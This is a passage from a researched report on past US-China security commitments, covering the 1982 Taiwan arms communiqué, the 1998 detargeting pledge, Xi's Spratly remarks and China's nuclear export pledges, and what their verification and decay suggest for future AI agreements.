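# What past US-China security agreements reveal about prospects for AI cooperation

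## What have the United States and China promised each other on security?

The United States and the People's Republic of China have made each other a few dozen security promises since 1972. They cover Taiwan, exports of nuclear and missile technology, military hotlines, the behaviour of ships and aircraft that meet at sea, commercial hacking, and the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl. The first came from President Richard Nixon's eight-day visit to China in February 1972. The two countries had no diplomatic relations then, and Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had made a secret trip the previous July, according to the timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Relations*. Nixon's visit produced the Shanghai Communiqué, in which each government stated its own position on Taiwan.

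Since 2024 the two governments have added a handful of statements about artificial intelligence. Their older security promises are almost the only evidence of how these statements will fare. Those promises differ widely in what they require a government to do and in whether the other side could detect a breach.

### Declaratory, narrow and verifiable commitments

A declaratory commitment is a statement of intent or principle with no agreed way to check whether a government keeps it. On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Short of nuclear war itself, it is hard to name anything a government could do that would plainly break this commitment.

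A narrow commitment is a promise about one defined act, good or group of actors. In October 1997, for example, China promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a Congressional Research Service report, lists this promise and many other Chinese export pledges with their dates.

A commitment is verifiable if the other side has a fair chance of detecting a breach in time to respond. In 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries reached an understanding on end-use visits, which are on-site checks that exported goods are in the place and use the buyer declared. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists the understanding among China's trade commitments. If an American official visits a Chinese factory and finds an exported machine missing, or is refused entry, the United States knows there may have been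 a breach.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a government keeps a commitment. That evidence can come from inspectors, exchanged data or each side's own intelligence. Some commitments can be checked by reading the law. When China puts a fentanyl chemical on its list of controlled drugs, anyone can see that it has done so, but not whether the police enforce the listing.

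One accord can be several of these kinds of agreement at once. The communiqué of 17 August 1982 dealt with American arms sales to Taiwan, a question the two governments had left unsettled when they established relations (Reagan Library, 1982). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) was still quoting its central paragraph in May 2026. That paragraph contains a declaratory statement, in which the United States disclaims any "long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan", and a narrow promise that sales will not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity. China can check the quantity without sending inspectors, because American law requires the government to notify Congress of large arms sales. Quality is harder to check, because there is no common unit for comparing a new aircraft with the discontinued one it replaces.

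### The legal forms

Under American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate approves it (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it without the Senate's consent. Executive agreements are far more common. The United States concluded 11,698 of them between 1939 and 1989, compared with 702 treaties, according to a State Department count in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. Presidents have relied on treaties even less since then.

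Even executive agreements on security are unusual between the United States and China. One example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which sets up regular talks on safety at sea. Most of the two countries' other security promises are political commitments, which are not legally binding. Some are joint communiqués, single texts that both governments issue, usually after their leaders meet. Others are memoranda of understanding, more technical documents that set out procedures, often between two ministries. Parallel unilateral statements are looser still, because there is no common text. Each government publishes its own account of what the two have settled, at about the same time.

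Whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties meant it to be, not on its title. Dalton (1994) wrote this in *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a State Department memorandum, and the current regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, applies the same test. Drafters show this intention through their choice of words. The United States told the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, that it uses "shall" and "agree" only in binding texts.

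Dalton reports the State Department's view that when a promise is not legally binding, no legal rules govern compliance or withdrawal, and a party may withdraw without legal penalty. Until it withdraws, it has given its word, and a breach brings "an appropriate political response". The United States puts the 1982 communiqué in this category. John Holdridge, the assistant secretary of state who presented it to the Senate, called it "not a treaty or agreement but a statement of future U.S. policy".

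Beijing gives the same documents more weight. A Chinese statement, published in English by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, describes upholding the one-China principle as both a US political commitment and the precondition for any relations. Beijing has also held that the 1982 communiqué overrides the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 US law that provides for supplying arms to Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation's *Determining U.S. Relations with China* reports that position and argues the reverse.

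Parallel statements leave the most room for such disputes. In November 2000 the Chinese Foreign Ministry promised not to help any country build missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed in return to lift sanctions on Chinese entities, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S* (2007) describes. Those two promises were at least compatible. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China listed eight results that the American fact sheet did not directly repeat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026) notes that the Chinese account also left out coal purchases and an investment board that the Americans had announced. The Council's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a similar gap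 after the May summit, when the White House named rare earths and China's main account did not.

Small differences in wording can matter too. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "halt the flow" of fentanyl ingredients into the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a pledge to crack down on exports. A government can crack down hard and still fail to halt a flow, so China could meet the second version of the pledge while breaking the first.

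The United States and China have almost no bilateral security treaties, though both belong to multilateral ones such as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992. One reason is that a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, a high bar for anything involving China, while a non-binding text needs no vote in Congress. The United States also told the Commission that it values non-binding texts for their flexibility. As Mulligan notes, a US statute generally bars the executive from accepting a militarily significant limit on American forces except by treaty or further legislation, but no accord with China has set such a limit. Non-binding texts receive less public scrutiny than treaties. Since 2023 the executive branch has had to send Congress its more important non-binding instruments, but the law exempts those that rest on Defense Department or intelligence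 authority, which would probably include a new memorandum between the two militaries.

### Twelve accords, 1972 to 2025

| Date and subject | Form | Means of checking | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972: Taiwan and the terms of the relationship | Joint communiqué | None | Both governments still cite it |
| 1979: diplomatic relations; unofficial US ties with Taiwan | Joint communiqué | Public conduct | Relations continue; "unofficial" in dispute |
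| 1982: US arms sales to Taiwan | Joint communiqué | US sales notices | Sales continue; China alleges breach |
| 1994: missile exports | Joint statement | US intelligence | Overtaken by the 2000 pledge |
| 1996–97: nuclear exports | Chinese assurances | Safeguards; US intelligence | Chinese reactors in Pakistan in dispute |
| 1998: military safety at sea | Executive agreement | Regular meetings | Active; met in November 2026 |
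| 2000: missile exports | Parallel statements | US intelligence | Chinese export rules since 2002; US complaints persisted |
| 2004: end-use visits | Ministry understanding | On-site visits | Visits depend on Chinese consent |
| 2008: defence telephone link | Ministry agreement | Whether anyone answers | In place; uneven use in crises |
| 2014: military notifications; rules for encounters | Two memoranda | Each side's own records; yearly review | Encounter rules reviewed in November 2026 |
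| 2015: commercial hacking | Parallel statements | Intelligence; security firms | US alleges continued theft |
| 2025: fentanyl ingredients, rare earths | Parallel statements | Drug lists; trade data | Runs to 10 January 2027 |

The two militaries held their annual maritime session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had applied the encounter rules that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The two presidents extended the 2025 deal, which was due to lapse in November, by two months. On hacking, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

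No entry in the table caps a weapon that either country owns. The 1998, 2008 and 2014 entries are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk that one side misreads the other without limiting forces or capabilities. Ben Rhodes, then a deputy national security adviser, said the 2014 memoranda aimed to "avoid inadvertent escalation", according to a press account that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command carried.

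### The conditions around every negotiation

That gap exists partly because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. China has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026), while the American stockpile is roughly six times China's present one. A cap at current levels would keep China's arsenal smaller, and an exact count would help an attacker plan. Peach reports that at a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts of the two countries) in July 2025, Chinese participants described their arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence and worried about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The Americans worried about where China's build-up would stop. The closest the two governments have come to nuclear arms control is a non-binding 2024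 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

Taiwan affects cooperation between the United States and China on other issues. China has repeatedly suspended military talks over American dealings with the island. Diplomats call this issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct in another. The United States can use linkage too. President Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and in September 2026 a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026).

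The United States and China often use export controls to bargain with each other. In November 2023, in exchange for Chinese action on fentanyl, the United States took a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Pacific Forum calls the delisting a rare case, and reports that by late 2024 China had put 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under control. China can also bargain with its rare earths, and at the September 2026 summit it wanted looser American controls on advanced chips.

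Congress cannot veto a political commitment, but it can legislate around one. It passed the Taiwan Relations Act within months of the 1979 communiqué, and its sanctions laws have repeatedly required penalties for Chinese missile sales. Presidents also change policy. The United States cut off military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and the Clinton administration resumed them in 1993, as Kan (2014) recounts in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. A political commitment has no exit procedure, so Chinese negotiators have to allow for the possibility that a new president who dislikes one will stop acting on it.

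### How far the record can carry an inference about AI

No success rate from this record deserves any weight in a forecast about AI, because the table has only twelve rows and they are not independent. The missile pledge of 2000, for example, is largely the 1994 pledge made again after trouble. The rate also depends heavily on a few judgments. If governments kept seven of the twelve, it would be 58 percent, but changing the verdict on two disputed cases would make it 42 or 75 percent.

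Much of the negotiating history is also secret, or was for a long time. On the day of the 1982 communiqué, President Ronald Reagan wrote an internal memo giving his interpretation of it. The American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)* now includes the memo alongside the communiqué. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* notes that Reagan also gave his view in a public statement accompanying the communiqué. The substance of the memo was published well before the government released the memo's official text in 2019. Outsiders therefore had a fair idea of what Reagan thought he had agreed to, but for decades they could not check it against the memo itself. Today's AI talks may also have produced internal documents that outsiders cannot see.

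Most published judgments on compliance come from American agencies. Kan's account of Chinese exports relies on intelligence reports that Congress required by law until it repealed the requirement in the intelligence act for fiscal 2013. The last public report she cites covers 2011. The reports mostly name Chinese "entities", and in 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified that some of these had acted without their government's knowledge, so it is uncertain whether Beijing broke a promise or failed to control an exporter in any given case. Chinese judgments reach the public mainly as protests. In August 2021 the Foreign Ministry put American arms sales to Taiwan at nearly $70 billion and called them a violation of the communiqués, according to Global Times' *China urges US to cut off military connection with Taiwan* (2021). This imbalance matters for AI because readers will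 find plenty of documentation of Chinese technology theft but very little, at least in English, of what Chinese agencies believe about American conduct.

Selection is probably the worst problem, because governments mainly sign promises they expect to keep. A kept promise may therefore only reflect what the signer would have done anyway. The table includes no promises that would have hurt the signer, because nobody made them. Analysts can learn more from a broken promise, which shows that the sacrifice required or the signer's control differed from what the signer expected, or that the signer never meant to keep it.

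Writers can also easily choose cases that suit their conclusion. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue against AI cooperation by citing the theft of Westinghouse's reactor designs, sanctions on North Korea, COVID-19 and climate pledges. They conclude that "all past precedent" points to Chinese bad faith. The Westinghouse case is a serious warning for any project that shares technology. But their list contains only failures, and it omits the nuclear export pledges, the maritime talks and the drug controls, which an optimist could use to make an equally one-sided list.

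A dozen related cases can support an argument about causes. If a promise failed because nobody could see the breach, or lasted because each side gave the other something in return, an analyst can check whether the same cause is present in a proposed AI accord. This comparison works best for proposals that resemble an entry in the table, such as an incident hotline or a statement of principle. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at the time, would require each government to give up part of a military and commercial lead, and neither has promised the other anything of that kind.

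## What happened to promises that nobody could check?

Neither the United States nor China has withdrawn from the 1982 communiqué on Taiwan arms sales, and each accuses the other of breaking it. Declaratory commitments between the two countries tend to erode in this way, gradually losing effect through reinterpretation, substitution or disuse while both governments go on citing the text. The communiqué is the best documented case because Washington has declassified many of its negotiating papers. The two countries' 1998 promise not to aim nuclear missiles at each other and Xi Jinping's 2015 remark about the Spratly Islands are much less well documented.

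### Arms for Taiwan

In the autumn of 1981 Beijing began pressing for a new communiqué and a date for ending American arms sales to Taiwan, as Kan recounts in the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan’s Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan*. The talks took ten months, according to *Negotiation of the 17 August 1982 U.S.—PRC Arms Communiqué* (2009). President Reagan would not give a date. On 9 July 1982 he refused even to affirm that ending the sales was the "ultimate objective", according to a White House memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Taiwan Arms Sales Volume II 1982 (6 of 13)* (2025).

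The drafters got past this impasse by having the United States "acknowledge" the Chinese principle on ending arms sales, which showed awareness of the principle without supporting it. Donald Gregg, an official on the National Security Council, proposed the word. He took it from the Shanghai Communiqué, which had used it to get past a similar disagreement over whether Taiwan belongs to China.

American officials knew how much room their wording left. In a cable of 10 July, they told their ambassador in Beijing that Reagan would go ahead with 60 more F-5E fighters for Taiwan, and that this was compatible with the draft's "gradual future reductions". In a cable to Taipei the same day, since published by the American Institute in Taiwan (the unofficial US embassy), they explained that the proposed ceiling allowed more sales than in the previous 18 months. Reagan had just approved an oral message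 telling China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that the United States would not sell arms to Taiwan "indefinitely", while Taiwan's president was to be told that sales "will continue". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the two leaders probably understood American policy differently.

The final text capped sales at the level of recent years and stated that the United States intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". It did not specify whether the level meant approvals or deliveries, whether to adjust it for inflation, or what would count as a resolution. To improve the atmosphere, China asked the United States to delay notifying Congress of the F-5E sale. In a memo on 15 August, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan that a delay was out of the question and that he planned to send the notice that week (Ronald Reagan Presidential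 Library, *Chinese Communique, August 1982 (3 of 3)*, 2020).

Reagan added in an internal memo of 17 August that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's "will be maintained". The second clause matters more because it conflicts with the communiqué, which caps American sales at past levels even if China's forces grow. Under the memo, sales have to rise when those forces do. Over four decades of Chinese military growth, nobody could have satisfied both. Shultz's staff drafted a milder public statement for Reagan, in which the United States "fully" expected China's approach to remain peaceful.

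Whether China accepted any such condition depends on how one reads the communiqué. In paragraph 4, China describes "striving for peaceful reunification" as a fundamental policy, and the American undertakings in paragraph 6 begin with the words "having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides". Kan therefore reads the Chinese policy as the premise of the American one. But paragraph 4 also begins with China's insistence that Taiwan is its internal affair, which makes the policy harder to read as a promise to a foreign government, and China does not renounce force anywhere in the communiqué. In talking points from that week, the White House said that the Chinese had refused to link the two subjects, but that the communiqué linked them anyway.

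Taiwan received separate promises, now known as the Six Assurances. In a cable on the day of the communiqué, Shultz listed them as follows. The United States:

- had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales
- had not agreed to consult Beijing about them
- would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing
- had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act
- had not altered its position on sovereignty over Taiwan
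- would not press Taiwan to negotiate.

Shultz wanted Taipei to announce these points as its own understanding, without mentioning Reagan.

For years afterwards the executive branch at least tried to appear compliant. From the early 1980s until 2001 it held annual arms talks with Taiwan and, in Kan's account, contrived "buckets" of annual sales whose values showed a decline. The great exception came in September 1992, two months before an election, when President George H. W. Bush announced at the Texas factory that made the F-16 that Taiwan could buy 150 of them, for about $6 billion. The F-16 was a better fighter than the F-5E, and the order was too large to fit a pattern of declining sales. Bush maintained that he was keeping to the communiqués. His defenders could point out that China was buying advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia and that the F-5E was out of production. China saw a breach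 of both the quality and the quantity limits. China has the better argument on the published text alone, and the American defence depends on Reagan's condition.

In *Threading the Needle*, a study for the EastWest Institute, Kok and Firestein (2013) tried to settle the matter by measuring the inflation-adjusted value of deliveries instead of announcements. They concluded that neither country was keeping its commitment, though both could offer reasons. The main American complaint was China's missile deployments opposite Taiwan. Shultz himself endorsed the study and repeated its conclusion. In a comment printed with the study, Da Wei, then at a Chinese state think tank, wrote that the US failure to keep its commitment had damaged its credibility among ordinary Chinese citizens.

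The same arguments returned in 2026. The Trump administration had approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, the largest ever. After the May summit in Beijing, it held back the $14 billion package, which consists mostly of air- and missile-defence interceptors. Trump had discussed the sales with Xi, and asked reporters whether he was supposed to refuse because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) contrasts this with Reagan's assurance that Washington would not discuss arms sales to Taiwan with Beijing. Shultz's wording, that the United States "has not agreed to consult", is weaker because it leaves a later president free to do so. An American diplomat could therefore affirm in June that Trump backed the Six Assurances while giving no date for the sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to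 Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*).

Before the September summit, sources told Reuters that Xi would probably invoke the 1982 communiqué. They said China also wanted a halt to deliveries of weapons Taiwan had already ordered, and was offering to pressure Iran in return (AsiaOne, *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales*, 2026). Xi did press Trump on Taiwan. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, thought Beijing might come to treat the pause as "a new baseline" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour*, 2026). Days later, Taiwan's defence minister said he had received no notice of any change (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

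The package was still stalled in mid-November. In *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026), Taiwanese defence analyst Kuo Yu-jen blamed limited missile production, not politics. So even a public pause has more than one explanation. 2026 also looks like a year of restraint only if one counts approvals rather than deliveries. Taiwan received its first F-16Vs, an upgraded model, in October and November 2026, under a sale approved in 2019, which China protested at the time as a violation. A backlog of almost $30 billion is still to be delivered.

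It is just as hard to judge whether China has kept its side of the bargain. Wu and Lai cite a count of about 5,448 Chinese fighter sorties toward Taiwan in 2025, and 2,401 in 2026 up to 12 November. But in June, the Chinese coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast. An American could cite the drop in flights to justify fewer arms sales, or the new patrols to justify more.

### The missiles that point somewhere else

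On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The United States had sought the agreement in the weeks before the summit (Erlanger 1998, *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*). China had resisted, wanting the United States to promise in return never to use nuclear weapons first. *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* (Diamond) reports that Clinton confirmed afterwards that he had not changed the American position on first use. China therefore appears to have dropped its demand.

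A missile's target is stored as data in a guidance or launch-control computer, so a satellite cannot detect a change to it. An inspector would have to read the computer itself, which neither military would allow, and would learn only what target it held at that moment. Diamond reports that critics' main objection is that crews can retarget the missiles in minutes. A government could therefore keep the promise throughout peacetime and break it undetected just before a launch, which is the only time the promise matters. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, since outsiders cannot see command arrangements either.

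Clinton overstated the agreement's effect when he said it would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. Removing a target might make a stray missile land somewhere harmless, but it would not help if a president ordered a launch by mistake, because the order would include targets. He also claimed two symbolic benefits, saying that the agreement showed "mutual confidence and trust" and calling it a counterweight to the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had conducted the month before. Its main practical use was probably to give him something to announce on the first presidential visit since the Tiananmen crackdown. That had some value, because the same summit produced a new arrangement for checking American technology exports, and leaders find it easier to accept an awkward arrangement alongside a friendly one.

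Nobody outside the two militaries can say whether either side has kept the promise. This is presumably why there has been little public dispute about it, so the lack of complaints does not show that the promise has worked.

### The Spratly Islands

Satellites could monitor China's conduct in the Spratlys almost daily. The Spratlys are a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several countries claim. By 2015 China was piling sand onto reefs there and building runways on it. Xi spoke about the work at the White House on 25 September 2015, beside President Barack Obama, the same day they announced their pledge on commercial hacking. He said China's construction did "not target or impact any country" and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands, according to Xinhua's English report, *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China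 Sea* (2015). (Nansha is the Chinese name for the Spratlys.) The Chinese phrase was *wuyi gao junshihua* (无意搞军事化), "no intention of engaging in militarisation".

Both versions describe an intention and make no promise about any particular weapon. They don't cover the rest of the South China Sea, though people often quote the remark as if it did. The remark seems to have had no negotiated text behind it. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, it surprised many American officials and its meaning was unclear.

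In August 2016, less than a year after Xi's statement, The New York Times' *New photos cast doubt on China's vow not to militarize disputed islands* described newly published photographs of hangars large enough for fighter jets. That December, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington research project that studies commercial satellite images, identified anti-aircraft guns and probable close-range defence systems on all seven Chinese outposts. In 2018, American press reports based on US intelligence described anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. On the fifth anniversary of Xi's statement, the State Department quoted it alongside a list of what had followed, including cruise missiles and military radar (VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea*).

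China's Defence Ministry responded to the December 2016 images without denying that China had built military facilities. It called the facilities necessary, mainly defensive and legitimate, and asked whether you wouldn't get a slingshot ready if someone were swaggering outside your door, referring to the US Navy. In October 2015, a month after Xi's visit, an American destroyer had sailed close to one of the artificial islands, and Chinese officials have argued ever since that such patrols are the real militarisation of the area.

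The reply is somewhat persuasive for guns that can only hit an approaching aircraft or missile, but much less so for anti-ship missiles that can reach vessels hundreds of kilometres away. It is also weak as a claim that circumstances had changed, because Obama said at the time that he had told Xi the United States would keep sailing and flying wherever international law allowed. Xi attached no condition about patrols to his statement, and China added one only later.

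### How the wording gave way

The Taiwan and Spratly disputes are more about what words mean than about facts. Anyone can look up an American arms sale or a photograph of a Chinese runway, but there is no agreed definition of "level" or "militarization", so better satellites would not have saved either commitment. Definitions would have been easy enough to write. For example, "level" could have meant the value of yearly deliveries in constant dollars, and a ban on "militarization" could have meant a ban on missiles above a certain range.

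The communiqué, however, was deliberately vague. Deng wanted an end to arms sales to Taiwan and Reagan would not agree to one, so a precise text would have exposed their disagreement and prevented any communiqué. Xi's remark may have been vague simply because nobody had asked him to define anything beforehand.

Each government also made its promise depend on a condition that the other had not accepted. For the United States, the condition was China's peaceful conduct toward Taiwan, and for China it was American restraint in the South China Sea. Neither condition is unreasonable, but the government making the promise also decides whether the condition still holds, and it has every reason to decide in its own favour. According to the July 1982 cable to Taipei, Washington would watch China's military production and deployment through its own intelligence, and any significant turn toward hostility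 would "invalidate" the understanding.

A complaints procedure might have slowed the decay by making the two sides argue about a particular sale or gun emplacement while they could still change it. The communiqué provides only for "appropriate consultations" on issues of common interest, and the Six Assurances state that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales at all. With nowhere to take a complaint about Taiwan, China has turned to issue linkage. Davenport notes that it cited arms sales to Taiwan when it discontinued talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024. A vague promise on one subject can therefore damage a more useful arrangement on another.

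### Something for critics to cite

Such statements arguably still matter, because they give critics a standard. The State Department's anniversary statement in 2020 would have been much weaker without Xi's words to quote. The quotation probably reduced China's credibility somewhat with governments that were already worried, but the missiles stayed, and it is difficult to find any effect on the reefs themselves.

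The evidence from Taiwan is better. American officials would hardly have contrived those declining buckets if the communiqué had meant nothing to them. In 1999 some of its opponents in Congress complained that pressure to "delay, deny, and reduce" sales had been prevalent since 1982, which is evidence that the communiqué was working at least a little. It worked because it named something officials could count, and because part of the American government wanted to be able to say it had complied. Xi's statement had neither advantage. But the communiqué's influence was limited. Officials used the buckets to manage the appearance of a decline, and the F-16 sale went ahead regardless.

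Vague texts can also give governments time. In July 1982 American officials expected Beijing to downgrade relations if it rejected their offer. The communiqué prevented that, and the two countries went on cooperating for the rest of the decade. A government facing a crisis may reasonably prefer that outcome, even if it leads to forty years of argument about what the government agreed to.

China had another chance to apply its standard in 2026. Xi was expected to cite the communiqué in Washington, and a large arms package was already on hold. If the sale never goes through, it will look like the restraint that the United States described in 1982. But Trump gave a different reason for the delay. He told Fox News in May that he was holding the package in abeyance and that "it depends on China".

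## Why did China's nuclear export pledges hold better than its missile export pledges?

China's nuclear and missile export pledges of the 1990s named particular goods and buyers, so they are much easier to judge than the 1982 communiqué on Taiwan arms sales. By the early 2000s, China had dropped its nuclear projects in Iran, and international inspectors had access to the power reactor it had built in Pakistan. But Chinese firms were still supplying missile parts and technology to both countries.

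Medeiros (2002) compared the two cases in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, partly through interviews with American and Chinese officials. He found that American pressure and rewards had changed Chinese policy on both but achieved much more on nuclear exports. He still gave American diplomacy a large role in a later book, according to the summary in the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*.

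China started with a poor record on nuclear exports. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, said that in 1982 China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the blueprint for a weapon China had already tested. Khan himself sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kan cites Khan's account and press reports that he sold the Chinese design to Libya.

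### Thirteen years without a certificate

American companies cannot sell a reactor to a country until Washington has a nuclear cooperation agreement with its government. China wanted such an agreement, and during the talks, in September 1983, it applied to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. President Reagan sent a signed agreement to Congress in July 1985. He had little in writing from China about its own exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* recounts. Chinese leaders had said publicly that they did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons and would not in future. Reagan's negotiator, Richard Kennedy, reportedly wrote down his own understanding of the details of Chinese policy. Edward Markey, a critic in Congress, complained that Chinese officials had nodded at this document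 but would not sign it.

Congress approved the agreement that December but attached conditions. Before any exports, the president had to certify to Congress that the two countries had an effective way to check that American goods stayed in peaceful use, and that China's own nuclear exports did not disqualify it under American law. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made these certifications. After the Tiananmen crackdown, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded "clear and unequivocal assurances" that China was not helping any other country acquire nuclear explosives. President Clinton later told Congress that the agreement had gone unused for so long because of continuing questions about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

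One of those contacts became public in early 1996. A Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which support the spinning rotors in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The sale was worth only about $70,000, but it exposed China to American sanctions. The Clinton administration decided not to impose them, and on 11 May China promised not to help nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping the agency uses to try to catch anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. A facility cannot be partly under safeguards, and Pakistan's enrichment plant had none.

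By the spring of 1997 China was asking for the 1985 agreement to take effect, and the White House was considering making this the centrepiece of President Jiang Zemin's state visit in October. In the seven weeks before the summit China issued its first nuclear export regulations and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that export nuclear goods. It also promised in a confidential letter to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright not to begin any new nuclear projects in Iran. It cancelled a uranium conversion plant there and suspended the sale of two power reactors. China was giving up business that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty allows its members to do under inspection.

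Clinton signed the certification on 12 January 1998, despite widespread doubts in Congress. In July 1997, 62 members had written to ask him not to certify, and in November the House voted 393 to 29 for a longer review. But Congress passed no law to stop him, and exports became possible in March 1998.

The United States could still withhold nuclear exports for years after the summit, because each one needed its own American licence or authorisation. The Energy Department reportedly held up 16 applications because the two sides disagreed about retransfers. The United States wanted a blanket promise that China would not pass the technology on, while China offered promises case by case. They agreed on a procedure only in September 2003, and Westinghouse signed its contract for four reactors, worth about $8 billion, in 2007. Robert Einhorn, the State Department official who defended the certification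 in Congress, said the Chinese would know that breaking their commitments "will jeopardize future cooperation".

### How well the nuclear pledges held

American intelligence at first saw little improvement in China's nuclear dealings with Pakistan. The director of central intelligence, in a report to Congress covering the second half of 1996, just after the May pledge, called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Later official judgments were milder. The US arms control agency reported "some contacts" in 1998, and in 2003 the CIA could not rule out that contacts continued. Some former American officials also suspected China of equipping a Pakistani heavy-water plant, though the Clinton administration reportedly denied it.

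China's pledge on Iran held better. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the public intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran in them. Kan is less reassured by the same series of reports. She notes that in February 2001 the CIA dropped its earlier remark that the pledge appeared to be holding, and in 2003 it reported "some interactions of concern".

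Both could be right if Beijing kept its pledge but some Chinese traders ignored it. Kan lists a company in Dalian that supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite, tungsten and special steel in 2007, and a Shanghai firm that in 2009 ordered 108 pressure gauges of a kind that centrifuges can use. These cases are serious, but far less so than supplying the uranium conversion plant that China had agreed to build. The pledge also came too late to prevent some of the damage. China had supplied Iran with uranium gas in 1991, and Iran used Chinese uranium gas in its early enrichment work.

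The dispute over reactors in Pakistan concerns a stricter rule, which China accepted when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Members are supposed to sell reactors only to countries that open all their declared nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and Pakistan does not. Just before joining, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma, and the other members let that one go ahead, but they did not think they had agreed to an open-ended exemption. China later promised a third and a fourth reactor, and in 2010 its Foreign Ministry argued that these were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan.

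China's reactor sales to Pakistan do not break its 1996 pledge, which concerned facilities without safeguards, because the IAEA inspects the reactors. The sales are harder to defend under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, because China never obtained an exemption for them. The group had given India an exemption in 2008, which made it harder to refuse Pakistan on principle, but the United States decided in 2010 to vote against exempting China's sales.

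The 1985 agreement was due to expire on 30 December 2015. The Obama administration asked Congress for another 30 years of cooperation, even though the assessment it sent with the renewal called the new reactors in Pakistan "inconsistent with" China's commitments to the group. *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2015), the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that May, includes a reminder that civil nuclear cooperation would cease without a new agreement. Two senators introduced a resolution against the renewal, but the Senate did not act on it before the review period ended in July.

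Letting the agreement lapse would have hurt Americans too. A law firm that represents the nuclear industry estimated that existing contracts supported about 8,000 US jobs directly and another 20,000 indirectly. The firm had an interest in a high estimate, but the sales were real. *Nuclear Cooperation with China*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the economic benefits seemed clear but concerns about export controls remained significant. Congress let the agreement continue despite those concerns in order to keep the economic benefits.

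### The M-11 and the ten missing kilometres

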